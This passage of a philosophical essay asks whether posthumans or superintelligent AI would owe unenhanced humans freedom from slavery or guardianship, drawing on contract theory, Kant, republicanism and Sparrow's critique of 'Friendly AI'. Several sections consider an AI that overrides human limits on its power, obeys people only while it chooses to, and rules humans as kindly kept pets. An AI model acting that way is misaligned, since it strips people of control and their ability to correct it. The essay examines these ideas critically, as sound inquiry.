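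Gauthier argues that rational people become disposed to keep their agreements with others who will do likewise, even when they could gain by cheating, but this applies only to agreements worth making. He also holds that people must not make the other side worse off before bargaining with them, so a robber may not steal someone's tools and then offer to sell them back. This rule protects only those with whom one hopes to cooperate. A posthuman that expected nothing from cooperating with unenhanced humans would therefore have no reason to accept either constraint. It might want their land but not their labour, for instance, and they would then have nothing to offer in exchange for being left in place.

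This reasoning shows that a posthuman might have no selfish reason to respect humans' rights. To conclude that it would have no duty to respect them, one must also assume that moral duties bind only those who gain from accepting them. Even then, the posthuman would be at liberty to take humans but would have no claim against others to keep them. It could gain such a claim against other posthumans if they all agreed to respect one another's ownership of humans.

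### Justification instead of bargaining

Other philosophers keep the idea of an agreement but prevent the strong from using their strength to get better terms. *Contractualism and Animals* summarises Rawls's theory as the view that morality consists of the rules rational agents would choose if they did not know their own qualities, including their intelligence. Someone who did not know whether she was a posthuman or a human would have a strong reason to reject slavery. But Rawls adopted Hume's assumption that questions of justice arise among people with roughly similar powers, none of whom could dominate the rest. A posthuman could therefore accept that the procedure was fair for those it covered but deny that it covered posthumans and humans together.

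The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), relies on justification rather than on ignorance. He holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism on animals* describes the parties as sharing "the aim of reaching free agreement". If a principle allows posthumans to own humans, a human can object that she would lose control of her whole life. If a principle forbids such ownership, a posthuman can object that it would have to clean its own house or build a machine to do it. The human's objection is much more serious, so she can reasonably reject the first principle, but the posthuman cannot reasonably reject the second.

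Her inability to resist does not weaken that objection. A woman who hands her purse to an armed robber has no bargaining power, but she still has good reason to object. This fits the idea that persons have their status because they can justify themselves to one another. Humans would also be in a better position than Hume's animals, because Scanlon's test gives standing to beings who can reason about principles, and humans can do so however much better posthumans are at it.

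A posthuman with an enormous amount to lose could still be a problem for Scanlon's theory. Scanlon compares individuals' objections and does not add up small benefits to many people, so a million slightly more comfortable posthumans could not outweigh one slave. But a single posthuman that would suffer terribly without human labour would have a serious objection of its own. The theory makes the strength of reasons decisive, and it cannot guarantee that the human's reasons will always be stronger.

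Kant's approach, if it works, shows that the posthuman would be contradicting itself. Risse gives a rough version of the argument, which starts from the premise that things have value only because rational beings choose and value them. Anyone who values something must therefore value the capacity to value. Other rational beings have relevantly the same capacity, so a being that treats theirs as worthless is rejecting something it must value in itself.

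The last step is the hardest to defend. A pianist may have to value her own hands if she values playing, but it does not follow that she must value every pianist's hands. A posthuman could likewise say that it values its own capacity for choice because it needs that capacity to pursue its goals, and that this gives it no reason to value anyone else's. To answer this, a Kantian has to show that the capacity matters in itself, whoever has it. Risse acknowledges that many able philosophers have rejected the argument. If it succeeds, he thinks humans are arguably rational enough for it to protect them from much smarter machines.

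### The people whom mutual advantage leaves out

The British political theorist Brian Barry objected to the idea of justice as mutual advantage, most fully in *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). Some people are so severely disabled that they can neither contribute to a cooperative scheme nor threaten anyone who leaves them out of it. If justice were a bargain for mutual benefit, they would have no claim to it. Barry thought this was backwards, because people ordinarily consider justice especially important when one side is much more powerful than the other.

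The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a related criticism in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that theories in the social-contract tradition, including Rawls's, tend to assume that the people who choose the rules are also the people the rules are for, and that these people are roughly equal in ability. Disabled people then receive consideration late or not at all. Her alternative starts from what every person needs to live with dignity, such as health, bodily integrity and control over their surroundings. In her view, people owe one another these things whether or not they gain by providing them.

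Gauthier accepted that his theory excludes people born with severe disabilities. Defenders of mutual advantage can say that relatives will insist on protecting such people, but some have no relatives. They can also say that anyone might become disabled and would want insurance, but this leaves out people who were disabled from birth. Both replies work even less well for humans living among posthumans, because posthumans might have no human relatives and would not expect to become ordinary humans themselves.

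Another reply is that the agreement need not be real. As Eggers notes in *A challenge to contractarianism*, critics sometimes assume that morality based on agreement must exclude small children and comatose patients because they cannot expressly consent, but modern contractarians such as Gauthier have only a hypothetical agreement in mind. This answers the objection about people who cannot consent, but the problem for unenhanced humans would be that they had nothing to offer. Making the agreement hypothetical does not solve that problem if the imagined bargainers still know how strong they are.

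If people believe they owe justice to the disabled, Barry and Nussbaum's objection gives them a good reason to reject mutual advantage as a complete account of justice. The objection would not persuade a posthuman who did not share that belief. Someone could persuade that posthuman only by appealing to its interests.

### The chance of meeting one's own superior

A posthuman with nothing to fear from humans might still fear its own successors. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Jean-Paul Van Belle (2026) proposes a principle he calls "recurprocity". A sentient artificial superintelligence (ASI) that treats humans well may expect, or at least hope, that its own successor will treat it the same way. He thinks the ASI should also consider its successor's successors. The word combines recursion with reciprocity, but humans do not have to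 give anything back, because the benefit would come from the successor, which might not exist yet.

Suppose a posthuman would gain 1,000 units from enslaving humans and lose 1,000,000 if a more powerful successor enslaved it. It thinks it has an even chance of meeting such a successor, and that treating humans well would raise its chance of good treatment in that case by one percentage point. Restraint is then worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 units, five times the gain from slavery. If treating humans well raised the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, restraint would be worth 500 units, half the gain from slavery.

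The result therefore depends on whether the posthuman's conduct would affect how its successor behaves. The successor might learn from the posthuman's example, or inherit laws the posthuman helped establish. But it might know nothing about the past, or not care about it. The posthuman could also try to prevent anyone from creating a being superior to it, which might seem safer than being kind to humans.

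A known end to the chain would be a bigger problem for this argument. The most capable being that could ever exist would have no successor to worry about, so it would have no reason of this kind to show restraint. Its predecessor would know this and could not expect restraint to earn it good treatment, so it would have no such reason either. The argument would then fail for every earlier being as well. It works only if posthumans are unsure whether they will be the last, or if their successors have some other reason to care how the weak are treated.

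A prudent posthuman would also try to choose a rule that protected itself but not humans. It might say that superior beings must respect anyone at least as intelligent as a posthuman, but its successor could just as easily set the minimum slightly above the posthuman's level. A rule protecting every person would be harder to adjust in this way, because its justification applies to the posthuman, the human and the successor alike. This gives the posthuman some reason to support the wider rule, though a successor powerful enough to ignore one rule could ignore the other.

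Humans may already be in the position Van Belle describes, expecting to meet a superior while having power over weaker beings. In Newsweek, Istvan proposes a version of Pascal's wager in which people grant robots rights in the hope that a future superintelligence will be grateful and spare them, though he admits it might be vindictive instead. So far, the possibility of meeting a superior does not seem to have changed how most people treat animals, which suggests that such prudence is a weak motive when the superior is hypothetical.

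### Trade and law with a much weaker party

It might also be prudent for posthumans to keep the peace because of what humans could do now. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) argue that humans and powerful AIs with different goals could end up in a trap where each has a reason to attack first. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. Both sides could then trade, and each would have something to lose from a war. Under this proposal humans would grant rights to AIs, but a stronger party could have the same reasons to respect the rights of humans.

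Trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. If a posthuman can produce 1,000 circuit designs or carry out 100 repairs in an hour, it gives up 10 designs for each repair it does. Suppose a human can produce one design or carry out two repairs in the same time. If the posthuman gives her 4 designs per repair, she earns 8 designs in an hour in which she could have made one. The posthuman gets two repairs for 8 designs, when doing them itself would have meant giving up 20.

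Trade would not guarantee that an unenhanced human could live on her earnings. She needs food, space and energy, and the energy that keeps her alive for an hour might run a machine that does 50 repairs. A posthuman would then gain more by taking the energy than by buying her work. Similarly, when engines became cheap, horses could still pull carts, but most owners no longer found them worth feeding. Trade also protects freedom only if it is more profitable than force, and a posthuman that could supervise slaves with almost no effort might prefer not to pay wages.

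The strong can use law to plan and settle disputes among themselves without fighting, while excluding everyone else. Slaveholders in the American South had contracts and courts, and those courts helped them recover runaways. Posthumans would have a selfish reason to include humans in their legal order only as long as excluding them would harm posthuman interests, for example because humans could disrupt trade or because rival posthumans would take the humans' side.

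Risse describes how people might lose this kind of leverage even without posthumans. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (2019), he points out that landowners once needed tenants, and factory owners needed workers and customers. If wealth came to depend on data and machines did most of the work, the rich might not need other people at all. He thinks demands for social justice depend on belonging to a shared economy, so people shut out of it would lose the grounds for making them. Claims based on common humanity would survive but would probably be "motivationally impotent". Barry would deny that people lose a claim to justice because others have stopped needing them. Risse's point about motivation is harder to dismiss, especially since humans and posthumans would have no common humanity to appeal to.

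### Whether superior reason would recognise the duty

If humans had nothing to trade and no way to resist, much would depend on whether very capable beings saw that slavery was wrong and cared. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) presents this as a dispute between followers of Hume and Kant. Humeans sharply separate beliefs from desires, so on their view a posthuman could know everything about slavery, including what it is like for the slave, and still want slaves. If Kant is right that morality follows from reason, Risse says, a superintelligence might be a model of ethical behaviour.

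Risse does not choose between them. He also considers Scanlon's idea of responding appropriately to things of value. A superintelligence might notice how remarkable the human brain is and respect humans for that reason. But animals have remarkable abilities too, and people have rarely respected them accordingly. Risse hopes that a superintelligence would do better. In the 2019 paper he says that we are "rather clueless" about how it would approach morality, since highly intelligent philosophers still disagree about the foundations. That uncertainty also weakens Agar's case for deferring to wiser beings, because they might not be wiser about morality.

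Van Belle is more willing to guess. He lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, each with a confidence level he calls subjective and tentative, and says no empirical evidence supports them. He has high confidence in recurprocity and in a precautionary principle that favors protecting beings whose sentience is uncertain over risking making them suffer. But he is just as confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs first and give less sentient species fewer rights and resources. He also expects superintelligences to differ from one another more than humans do, so the good ones might be better, and the evil ones worse, than anyone can imagine. He has low confidence that greater sentience brings a stronger morality, partly because power corrupts.

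These principles are compatible with very different treatment of humans. A being that gave humans fewer resources than itself might still refuse to own them, but Van Belle does not say where the reduction in rights would stop. To improve humanity's standing, he imagines a superintelligence scoring humanity on its contribution to creating ASI, and perhaps valuing humans for experiences it could not have itself. These suggestions do not set a limit either. A right not to be a slave cannot depend on such a score, since a child who had contributed nothing would need that right as much as an engineer who had helped create ASI. Being valued may even put humans in danger, as it does rhinoceroses, which Van Belle notes some people value for their horns.

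Van Belle also assumes that a sentient superintelligence would act on its moral beliefs, but people often do things they believe to be wrong. A posthuman might follow Scanlon's argument, find no mistake in it and keep its slaves anyway. If the argument is sound, the posthuman would be violating a duty it understood. Its indifference would not excuse it, just as a thief is not excused by being certain he won't be caught.

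Bernard Williams (1929–2003) argued that someone has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On his view, a posthuman indifferent to human suffering might have no reason to free its slaves. Williams still thought we could call such a person cruel or brutal. The slaves could say the same of their owner, but they would have little hope of changing its mind.

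## Benevolent rule and the status of a pet

A posthuman that cared about humans might feed them and cure their diseases but give them no say in how they lived. It would meet Hume's demand for gentle treatment, and its humans might be healthier and happier than people are now.

Marvin Minsky's remark about pets is the best-known description of such a life. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) traces it to Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* magazine article about an early robot. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". The quotation continues, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky later complained that the article had misquoted his forecast of how soon machines would match human intelligence, so these may not be his exact words either.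 As printed, the remark is a prediction about power and does not claim that machines would have a right to keep anyone.

### The case for guardianship

Moral equality does not by itself rule out guardianship. The political scientist Robert Dahl, quoted in Baku Research Institute's *democracy or epistocracy a choice between two values*, reasoned that guardianship would be desirable if everyone's good deserves equal consideration and superior guardians could best ensure it. Posthumans could therefore regard humans as their equals and still govern them. Dahl, who defended democracy, added a presumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless someone can show convincingly that they are not. No human ruling class has shown this, but posthumans might.

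The classic attack on paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin separates two claims in Mill's principle. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason to restrict someone's freedom. The second, which a defender of guardianship has to reject, is that the person's own good is never a good enough reason. According to *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, Mill mainly worried that states would abuse their power in the name of protecting people and that they would misjudge what was good for others. Posthumans might be less prone to both faults. A posthuman with more self-control than any human ruler might resist corruption, and one that had studied a woman's whole life might predict better than she could what would make her happy.

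Mill excluded children from his harm principle, along with peoples he called barbarians. He considered despotism over such peoples legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A posthuman could use the same exception to justify ruling unenhanced humans, but Mill's example mostly shows how easily clever rulers misjudge unfamiliar people as incompetent.

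Knowing better than someone does not normally entitle anyone to take over her decisions; a dietician may not empty her neighbour's fridge. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a paper whose title refers to political rule by the wise, accepts this but argues that taking over is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. The political philosopher David Estlund likewise thinks that even if people have a right against paternalism because they are sovereign over their own lives, the limits of that right depend partly on their competence. Posthumans would easily do better than humans at many things, but it is less obvious that an ordinary adult, whose abilities have not changed, could become incompetent just because posthumans exist.

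Daniel Wikler's "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement" (2009) argues that enhanced people could be justified in restricting the rights of unenhanced people to protect them. His main example, quoted in Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009), concerns people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities. On certain farms, they often do not seem dull to themselves, but they do as soon as they move to the city. The majority has arranged city life to suit itself, so people who managed well on the farm become incompetent there, though their minds have not changed. They now need supervision, and society takes away some of their rights to protect them. Wikler thinks a humane society would preserve as much free choice as safety allowed, but he denies that everyone has a natural right to self-determination that forbids any arrangement in which less talented people do badly.

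As Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) explain in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Wikler distinguishes two views of what qualifies someone for full civic status. On the relativistic view, it depends on how a person's abilities compare with other people's, so ordinary adults could lose it once enough others had overtaken them. On the threshold view, a person needs only enough ability, however much cleverer others are. This resembles Buchanan's threshold for personhood but may not protect humans in the same way, because a threshold of competence can move, as the farm example shows. If managing one's affairs becomes harder, a person can fall below the threshold without becoming any less clever or losing any moral status.

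Wikler asks whether people engineered to be smart would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humanitarian intent. His answer, which Hanson quotes, is "In a word: yes." Bostrom and Savulescu describe this as a tentative yes and report that under some circumstances enhanced people might even have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically. Hanson considers the question a good test for anyone who thinks a superior mind justifies ruling others' lives, since they should be willing to be ruled by future people with much better minds.

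### A contract too hard to read

Suppose posthumans buy and sell homes with a standard contract in which the monthly payment depends on forty quantities that all affect one another. A posthuman sees the dangers as quickly as most adults today would see the danger of a loan at 200 per cent interest. An unenhanced human who signs the contract may lose her home. The table gives invented figures for four ways of dealing with the problem.

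| Arrangement | Homes lost per 100 humans | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Humans sign alone | 40 | The human |
| Posthumans offer a simpler contract | 6 | The human |
| Humans sign after getting advice | 4 | The human |
| A guardian signs for them | 1 | The guardian |

Guardianship saves 39 more homes in every 100 than leaving people to sign alone, but only three more than giving them advice. A defender of guardianship has to show that saving those three homes justifies taking the decision away from all 100 people, most of whom would have kept their homes anyway.

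Wikler takes the drawbacks of simplification seriously. Nobody rebuilds a city as a farm for the sake of its least able residents, and posthumans might gain a great deal from complicated institutions. But they could keep the forty-variable contract for dealings with one another and offer humans a shorter one, much as banks have special rules for ordinary customers. If they refused, and then took away humans' rights for failing to cope, they would be relying on an incompetence they had created and could easily have avoided. Similarly, a government that printed ballot papers only in Latin could hardly cite spoiled votes as proof that people were unfit to vote.

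Advice leaves the decision with the human, but she may have to take most of it on trust. Patients often have to trust a surgeon in this way, but they can still refuse the operation or ask another surgeon. A posthuman adviser could be harder to refuse or replace. On one account that Cholbi (2016) finds in Mill, paternalism interferes with a person's liberty to act as she chooses. An adviser that knew which words would make her agree could control what she chooses without interfering with that liberty. Advice protects self-rule only if she can get it from more than one source and the advisers do not manipulate her.

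A third reply is to restrict a person only in the task that causes the trouble. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship laws can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. A woman who could not safely sign the contract could still choose her work, her religion and her friends.

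Expert knowledge may settle only part of a medical decision. Suppose one treatment would give a singer ten more years but ruin her voice, and another would give her six years and preserve it. A posthuman doctor would know the odds far better than she did, but the decision also depends on how much she cares about singing. Even if the doctor could predict her answer, it would have no reason to decide for her when it could ask.

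Politics is harder to divide into tasks. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas imagines institutions too sophisticated for ordinary people to take part in. If posthumans set up such institutions, humans could still vote on local schools, hospitals and land, but the posthumans' decisions about energy or climate could affect them as much as anything they voted on.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies to Wikler that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to cognitively normal ones. This argument requires the standard of competence to stay the same when enhanced people make life more complicated. A fixed standard seems right for the general ability to form and change plans, but is less convincing for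 particular dangers. Mill thought a bystander could seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the person did not want to fall into the river. If posthuman traffic moved too fast for humans to see, a liberal could likewise accept barriers along the road, but this would not justify deciding where people may go once they have crossed.

### Why a kind owner is still an owner

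Sparrow argues that guardianship would be a disaster even if it went well. He is writing about superintelligent AI and what people worried about its dangers call the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to ensure that such machines keep taking account of human interests. His reasoning also applies to any other posthumans with that much power. He draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose leading contemporary defender is Philip Pettit. Republicans hold that freedom requires the absence of domination as well as the absence of interference.

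On Pettit's definition, someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to that person. Suppose a posthuman has always let a man choose his job, home and friends, but could stop him from moving house tomorrow. For Pettit, interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can interfere at will and nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. Because nothing forces this posthuman to track the man's interests in that way, it dominates him even though it has never overruled him. Similarly, a dog may roam the house freely, but only for as long as its owner allows it.

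Tax inspectors interfere with people, but Pettit does not think that all taxation is domination, because power need not be arbitrary if the people it affects can effectively contest how it is used. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason", which involves two requirements. Rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to check the rulers' power, in the last resort by overthrowing them. A kindly posthuman could easily meet the first requirement by holding hearings, listening patiently and often changing its mind. But humans could not make it do any of this, and if it stopped listening, they would have no way to resist.

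Sparrow considers an arrangement in which humans make the decisions and the AI only carries them out. He agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But writers on superintelligence expect it to be able to defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so it would obey humans only as long as it wanted to.

Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without having to bow and scrape. Sparrow notes that an AI is unlikely to have eyes and that looking into its cameras would not reassure anyone. He expects that humans would pander to their rulers, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the rulers might react. He says many women and employees already know what it is like to live under someone who can make trouble for them on a whim.

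The eyeball test is less reliable than the definition because it depends on people usually being able to tell whether someone dominates them. A posthuman with a friendly face and a perfect understanding of human psychology could put its wards so completely at ease that they would look it in the eye even though they could not overrule it.

Sparrow concludes that being a pet means being enslaved. This sense of slavery is broader than the Geneva treaty's, which requires someone to exercise a power of ownership. A guardian that never claimed to own its wards would not be a slaveholder under the treaty. But its wards, like the slaves of even the kindest slaveholder, could live as they wished only while someone else allowed it.

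### States, giants and parents

The argument may also condemn every state, since a government strong enough to protect its citizens could crush any one of them. Republicans answer that citizens can contest what the government does through courts, elections and protest. Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that citizens would still be dominated by one another, because any large enough group could combine to subjugate the rest. In Bostrom's example, the tallest nine-tenths could enslave the shortest tenth, so short people would be dominated even though nobody has ever planned to enslave them. If everyone is dominated all the time, domination cannot be what makes posthuman rule especially bad.

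A republican can reply that domination comes in degrees. Millions of tall people would have to agree on a plan to enslave short people and trust one another to carry it out, and many would refuse, whereas a single all-powerful posthuman would only have to change its mind. This is a good answer, and it implies that posthumans would dominate humans less if their power were divided among many independent posthumans, or limited by law, than if one mind held the same power.

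The philosopher Matthew Kramer questions whether unused power makes anyone less free. He imagines a giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could rule them all but hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the giant takes away none of their freedom, because there is practically no chance that he will interfere. On Pettit's definition, the giant still dominates them. Many people will agree with Kramer about the giant, but a guardian decides every day what its wards may do, so even someone who thinks that only actual or likely interference matters can object to its rule.

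Sparrow also says that humans would be unfree even under an AI ruler that would never want to act against their interests, because it could still harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine limited in this way would be an agent at all. He also warns that the machine's fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.

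That last problem may be more serious than Sparrow suggests. Pettit's definition requires power to track people's interests as they themselves judge them. A ruler incapable of wanting to harm a woman might still forbid her to climb mountains because it was certain that climbing was bad for her. It would dominate her despite its goodwill. If it were also incapable of overriding her considered judgement, she would be free, but it would be closer to a servant than a ruler. Sparrow recognises that the machine would be less free, and sees a "profound tension between AI's freedom and our own".

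Parental authority is the hardest case for the argument. Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* describes a society, the Namuh, in which the strong and intelligent Tluda protect and provide for the weak and ignorant Dlihc. The names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards. The fable makes an ordinary family sound like one caste ruling another, and it raises the question of why readers accept parental rule but not caste rule.

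Parents' power over their children is acceptable partly because it is supposed to end. Good parents prepare their children to live without them, and courts can step in if parents are cruel. A posthuman guardian of human adults would not plan to end its rule unless it saw enhancement as a way of growing up, in which case it might offer people their freedom once they became posthuman. Children become independent just by turning eighteen, but these adults would first have to give up the human lives they wanted to run for themselves.

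Even if guardianship always involves a loss of freedom, the loss might be worth it. Suppose eight billion self-governing humans had a one-in-ten chance of wiping themselves out this century, and guardianship would reduce that chance to one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths would fall from 800 million to eight million. Sparrow says the benefits of giving up freedom would have to be spectacular, and a reduction this large would meet that standard.

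A large benefit is a good reason for people to accept guardianship, but it is not obviously a reason to force it on them. Doctors may not force a transfusion on a competent adult who refuses blood on religious grounds. The cases differ because her refusal endangers only herself, while people who insisted on keeping the means to destroy humanity would endanger everyone. Mill's harm principle would allow a posthuman to stop them in order to protect others. But the posthuman could do this by dismantling nuclear weapons and guarding dangerous laboratories, without deciding whom anyone married or what they did for a living.

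### Agreeing to have a master

Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he regards the prospect as a "threat rather than promise". If guardianship is wrong because people have no control over it, their consent might seem to make it acceptable.

Mill thought that society should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave, even if he consents. Respect for freedom is the reason to let people make their own choices, but this man would be using one choice to give up all his later ones. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that he "should be free not to be free". His argument also applies to permanent guardianship, however kind the guardian, because it concerns the choices a person gives up and not how the master behaves. It does not apply to someone who can change her mind, like a sailor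 who takes orders for one voyage.

It would be difficult to give humans a real right to leave. If a posthuman guardian were too powerful to resist, humans could leave only if it let them, so its promise to release them would be no more secure than its goodwill. For the right to be real, somebody else would need enough power to enforce the humans' decision.

Wikler's argument also casts doubt on whether humans could validly consent to guardianship. If ordinary adults were too incompetent to sign a housing contract, they could hardly be competent to sign away control of their whole lives. A defender of guardianship could answer that the second agreement is easier to understand, since people know roughly what it means to let someone else decide. But the terms would matter enormously, and posthumans would presumably write them. Stronger evidence that humans could not manage their own affairs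 would also give their agreement less weight.

If six billion people voted for guardianship and two billion voted against it, the two billion would not have consented. Democracies also bind minorities, but a minority can hope to win the next vote and repeal the law. Permanent guardianship would end that hope and bind people who were not yet born. Even the votes in favour might be weak evidence of consent if posthumans already controlled the food and energy supply, because refusing could be too dangerous. Consent would carry most weight if humans gave it for a limited time, in a real emergency, while they could still manage without the help.

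### Members instead of pets

The pet comparison assumes that humans are entitled to own dogs. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject this in *Zoopolis* (2011), a political theory of animal rights. They argue that domesticated animals should have a form of citizenship in the societies they live in and should not be property. Humans took these animals' ancestors out of the wild and bred them to depend on people. In their view, humans therefore owe these animals a place in the community. Some other defenders of animals would let domesticated species die out because they regard dependence on humans as degrading. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that everyone depends on others to some degree, and that dependence is compatible with dignity.

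Dogs cannot vote or debate laws, so their citizenship must take another form. Donaldson and Kymlicka give them a right to live where they do and to have their interests count as part of the public good. They also think animals can help shape the rules they live under, through what they call dependent agency. A dog shows what it likes by pulling towards the park or refusing to get into the car, and people who know it well can interpret this and speak for it. The model comes from work on citizenship for people with severe intellectual disabilities, who may also need someone they trust to help them express what they want.

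If this is right, posthumans would have no right to own humans, even if they saw humans as humans see dogs. Many humans in a posthuman world would resemble domesticated animals in their dependence. If posthumans had created that dependence by rebuilding the economy so that nobody could live without their machines, they would have a reason to include these humans as members of their society. Humans who had never joined that economy would be closer to wild animals, which Donaldson and Kymlicka treat as sovereign communities with a right to their own territory. These humans would then have a right to the secluded settlements that Bostrom describes in the FAQ.

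Critics can object that a dog's citizenship changes little, because people still decide what its behaviour means. An owner who wants to stay at home can always conclude that the dog is tired. Domination would therefore continue after animals changed from property to members, at least for animals that cannot dispute what others say on their behalf. A human could tell an assembly that a posthuman had misstated her wishes, but she would need a vote or an independent court to make the assembly take notice.

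## How equal rights could be enforced

A court ruling in a human's favour protects her only if someone can make the losing side obey it. Today that is usually possible, because even a very rich or strong person cannot defeat the police, the courts and the army together. A society of humans and posthumans could adopt equal rights and still be unable to enforce them if nobody could arrest a posthuman.

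### Bostrom's case for ordinary institutions

Bostrom responded to the prediction of "slavery or slaughter" by arguing that laws and institutions already protect citizens of very unequal abilities from one another. In his view, enhancement would add more people at the upper end of an already wide range of abilities. He expects a continuum of modified people rather than two camps that could go to war.

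His example of height shows why the continuum matters. Suppose someone tried to organise the tallest nine-tenths of the population to enslave the shortest tenth. The people just above the dividing line would have to help enslave neighbours half an inch shorter, and would then be the shortest people still free, so they would have good reason to report the plot. This would be true wherever the organisers drew the line. But if every adult were either under six feet tall or over nine, the gap would be an obvious place to draw it, and none of the tall would need to fear being next.

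The argument also holds only if no group can overpower the people who enforce the law. A strong man may be able to beat one police officer, but the officer can call twenty others, and the law works as long as twenty are enough. The enforcers must also be willing to protect the weak, which the sheriffs and judges of the slaveholding South were not.

Suppose a city of a million people has 10,000 enhanced residents, who at first are only modestly more capable than their neighbours. They need four hours' sleep, remember most of what they read, and reason about as well as the cleverest people alive today. A council of 100 elected members makes the law. The enhanced win ten seats, ten times their share of the population, but they still need 41 other votes to pass anything. A quarter of the judges are enhanced, but if the court picks jurors at random, almost nine out of ten juries of twelve have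 no enhanced member. Nearly all of the city's 3,000 police officers are unenhanced. If an enhanced factory owner locks his workers in and keeps their wages, the workers can complain, a judge can issue a warrant, and the police can break down the door.

Bostrom's argument works in this city. The enhanced may have too much influence, as rich people often do now, but they cannot enslave anyone without help from people who have no reason to give it. The difficulty is keeping the city this way, or preparing for a time when the police can no longer stop the enhanced by force.

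### Keeping the gap small

Transhumanists want enhancement to be widely available. If everyone in the city could have what the 10,000 have, there would be no enhanced minority. But whether other people can catch up depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose public clinics offer each enhancement five years after private ones do. If the best available capacities improve by 5 per cent a year, the private clinics' patients are always about 28 per cent ahead. If capacities double every year, those patients are always 32 times as capable as everyone else.

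Some people would also refuse enhancement. The philosopher Alfred Archer, in *Moral Enhancement and Those Left Behind*, discusses drugs meant to improve people's character, but the reasons he gives for refusing them apply to other enhancements too. People may worry about side effects, fear becoming less free or less authentic, or have religious objections. If these doubts are reasonable, Archer argues, nobody can dismiss what the refusers lose as their own fault.

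Wide access to enhancement could leave fewer unenhanced people to protect, but it could also make those who refused it less safe, because they would have fewer votes. If 99 per cent of residents in a city of one million accepted enhancement, the 10,000 who did not would have perhaps one seat on the council, and few juries would include any of them.

In *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, the Australian writer Russell Blackford (2005) proposes limiting the gap in ability between enhanced and unenhanced people. He generally favours letting people enhance themselves and thinks the law should not treat enhancement as a crime like theft or fraud. But he thinks humans invented morality to live together, and could do so only because they had evolved to empathise with one another, sympathise with any being they can imagine suffering, and recognise a fair bargain. In his view, too large a gap could strain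 the social contract that rests on these capacities.

For the same reason, Blackford would avoid creating intelligent beings who could not empathise with humans, or whose faces humans could not read. He sees a strong case against creating conscious AI. He concedes to Annas that enhancement could lead to genocidal conflict in an extreme case, but he thinks the risk would be high only if people widely used unwise enhancements or created persons they could not relate to. His limit has a better target than the treaty Annas and his colleagues proposed, because it restricts the gap in power and leaves cloning legal, subject to safety rules. The part about empathy is less convincing as a safeguard against slavery, since slaveholders could read their slaves' faces.

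A limit on the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people requires a way to measure it, and Blackford gives no figure. If the city allowed people to have up to twice the average human memory, it would have to decide what to do about a woman with an ordinary memory who could link her mind to nine others. Residents could also travel to another city for enhancements that theirs prohibited, and if that city's companies began to win all the contracts, voters would be tempted to abandon the limit. But the limit does have an advantage, because the city could enforce it while it still had the power to arrest violators.

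### Writing the rights in early

Another way to use the early period is to settle everyone's rights before the balance of power changes. In *Posthuman Rights*, Woody Evans (2015) expects the relationship to favour humans heavily at first. If posthumans become more numerous or influential, they may start to favour themselves at humans' expense, as humans now do with animals. Evans therefore thinks debates about posthumans' rights should also cover what posthumans owe humans. He would not let either group control the other.

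Hughes would make every person a citizen. The sociologist Steve Fuller, in *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity*, also wants citizenship to be open to humans, animals and machines, but candidates would have to earn it. His model is a republic, whose members admit those they are willing to treat as equals, with the same rights and duties. They would set a test based on the Turing Test, in which a human judge questions a hidden respondent that may be a machine. The test takes no account of what the candidate's body is made of. Public programmes would help candidates reach the standard, much as compulsory schooling has prepared children to be citizens.

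Fuller's proposal protects newcomers against prejudice but doesn't protect existing members if the test for citizenship becomes harder. He says that people born in the republic should have no privilege over those who earned their place. Suppose the city's human council admits any being that can explain the law and defend its own choices. Fifty years later, a council with a posthuman majority decides that citizens must be able to follow a budget with ten thousand interacting variables. Most humans would fail, and the posthumans could truthfully say that they were following the founders' principle. Fuller recalls that people once had to prove their fitness for citizenship by managing property successfully. The public programmes might help humans pass the new test, but probably by enhancing them, so people who refused enhancement would have to give up their citizenship.

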